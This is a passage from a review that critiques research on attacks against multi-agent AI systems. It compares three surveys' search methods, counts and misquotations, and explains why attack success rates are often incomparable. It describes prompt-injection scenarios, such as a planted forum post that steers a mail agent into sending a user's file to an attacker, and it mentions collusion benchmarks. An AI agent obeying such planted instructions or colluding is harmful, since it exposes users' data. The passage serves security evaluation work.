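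Twenty-one works evaluate effects that one agent might also suffer, but only six of them compare a group of agents with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group, but not whether having several agents made it easier. The audit's list marks eight works as having a single-agent comparison, two more than its text does, possibly because the text counts only works among these 21.

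Another count covers 36 works on effects with no meaningful single-agent equivalent. Twelve of these vary the relation under study, for example by removing a connection between agents. The two counts add up to more than 44, so at least 13 works appear in both.

Forty-two works begin with a fixed list of agents, and the other two let agents start new ones under a single administrator. These tests can measure what a hostile agent does once inside, but provide little evidence about how it gets in, how trust in it changes or how an operator removes it. The experiments that put poisoned documents directly into a search index have a similar limit.

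A full record of a run doesn't necessarily reveal the cause of a failure either. It may show that the web researcher read a planted instruction, then the orchestrator updated its notes, then the mail agent sent a message, but the user might have asked for that message anyway. Of the 20 works that use full records, only Agent-BOM has an explicit graph of which events depended on which, according to the audit. Yang and colleagues recommend such graphs, followed by a controlled rerun. Here, an investigator would delete the planted instruction, repeat the run and see whether the mail agent still sent the message.

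Reusing a test on another system is also difficult. ACIARena, one of the audited benchmarks, provides interfaces for adding systems, attacks and defences. RiskLab lets researchers add risk detectors, and A2ASecBench uses a language model to adapt attack descriptions to different scenarios. Their formats differ, so moving an attack from one to another would require converting it, and the converted attack might no longer test the same thing.

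### Why two rates of 60% may not be comparable

The 13 works that compute an attack success rate use different units and criteria, which can matter a lot. In an invented example, two studies each run an attack 100 times, on different pipelines, using a forum post that tries to make the mail agent send a file to the attacker.

| Result | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs in which an agent opened the post | 50 | 100 |
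| Runs in which the instruction reached the orchestrator | 40 | 60 |
| Runs in which the mail agent sent the file | 30 | 0 |
| What the study counts as success | The file was sent | The instruction reached the orchestrator |
| Which runs the study includes | Those in which an agent opened the post | All |
| Reported attack success rate | 30 / 50 = 60% | 60 / 100 = 60% |

Which pipeline is safer depends on what counts as a successful attack, even when both studies are judged by the same criterion. If success means sending the user's file, the attack succeeds in 30 runs (30% of the total) in Study A and in none in Study B. If it means reaching the orchestrator, the attack succeeds in 40% of Study A's runs and 60% of Study B's, which makes Study A's pipeline the safer one.

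Reported success rates can also differ because studies allow different numbers of attempts. If a study counts an attack as successful when any of three independent attempts works, a 26% chance per attempt gives a success rate of about 60% (1 − 0.74³). Some of the figures in earlier sections count success this way. *The Dark Side of LLMs* counted a model as vulnerable after a single success in up to 18 runs, and the Gray Swan figures allow 15 attempts.

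Yang and colleagues propose naming the unit of an attack success rate, such as "per-run" or "per-message", and defining which event counts as a success. For an attack that spreads, they also propose reporting separate figures for each stage. Those figures would show that Study B's pipeline stopped 40 attacks before they reached the orchestrator and the other 60 before the mail agent sent the file, so its developer could see where the pipeline resists the attack. The figures would also show that half of Study A's runs never tested the pipeline's resistance.

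### How reliable the surveys are

The surveys differ in how easily another researcher could repeat them. Chu searched four databases for work from January 2021 to April 2026 and lists the search terms. The search found 1,634 records, of which 1,121 remained after removing duplicates, 313 after checking titles and abstracts, and 116 after a full reading. Yang and colleagues searched major venues and indexes and followed citations in both directions, but their description of the search omits the search terms and cutoff date. They plan to release the list of works with the final version of their paper. Wibowo and Polyzos name their databases and keywords but don't say how many works they reviewed.

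All three rely partly on preprints, which is hard to avoid in a field this young. Yang and colleagues' main set contains 115 works that had passed peer review or collected at least ten citations. The other 82 works (42%) met neither criterion, and the researchers use them more selectively. In Chu's survey, 26 of the recent papers fell below the usual citation threshold but were included because they addressed thinly covered areas. The number of papers in those areas therefore depends partly on the inclusion rule.

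One person placed all the papers in Chu's grid, and no second coder checked the decisions. Random changes to the placements left the main percentage below 9%, but such a test can't detect a consistent bias. The text also gives inconsistent counts, with 18 defence papers in one place and 15 in another, and 44 papers from 2025 and 2026 in one place but 53 in its yearly totals.

The survey's accounts of other studies need checking against the originals. It attributes a mean attack success rate of 73% to the paper it lists as *MCPTox*, but the average in that paper was 36.5%, and the highest rate for any model was 72.8%. It also says Khodayari and colleagues confirmed that indirect prompt injection is prevalent in production, but they found planted instructions on about eight web pages in a million, and the models they tested rarely obeyed them.

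The surveys draw on some of the same studies, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. At least six works that Chu cites on coordination also appear in Yang and colleagues' survey, including *Agent Smith* and the collusion benchmark Colosseum. But of the ten benchmarks Chu lists, only Colosseum appears by name among the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues list. Chu's finding that no benchmark tests attacks across sessions therefore applies only to a small selection of benchmarks, most of them designed for single agents.

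Each survey also has a table comparing it with earlier ones on dimensions its authors chose. Wibowo and Polyzos's table has columns for single, closed and open systems, and only their own survey covers all three. Chu's has columns for layers, time classes and formal claims, and only Chu's survey has all of them. These tables help a reader see what is new, but they are little help in judging which survey is more accurate.

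The surveys are weakest on how often attacks happen in deployed systems. Yang and colleagues caution that an attack's success in a benchmark doesn't mean the same failure is common in practice. Chu's search largely excluded vendor advisories, security conference talks and reports by professional testers, where real incidents are likely to appear. In the Postmark case, someone used a malicious tool server outside a laboratory, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks happen.

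A rough estimate of the number of harmful runs is

H = N × e × s

where N is the number of runs, e the share in which an agent reads planted content and s the attack's success rate when that happens. Most benchmarks measure something like s. If an agent opened pages at random, Khodayari and colleagues' figures would put e at about eight in a million and s at no more than 8%, or fewer than one obeyed instruction per million pages. For an agent sent to a page that the attacker controls, e is close to 1, and the same s would produce up to 80,000 per million. Neither Chu nor Yang and colleagues estimate e for systems in use.
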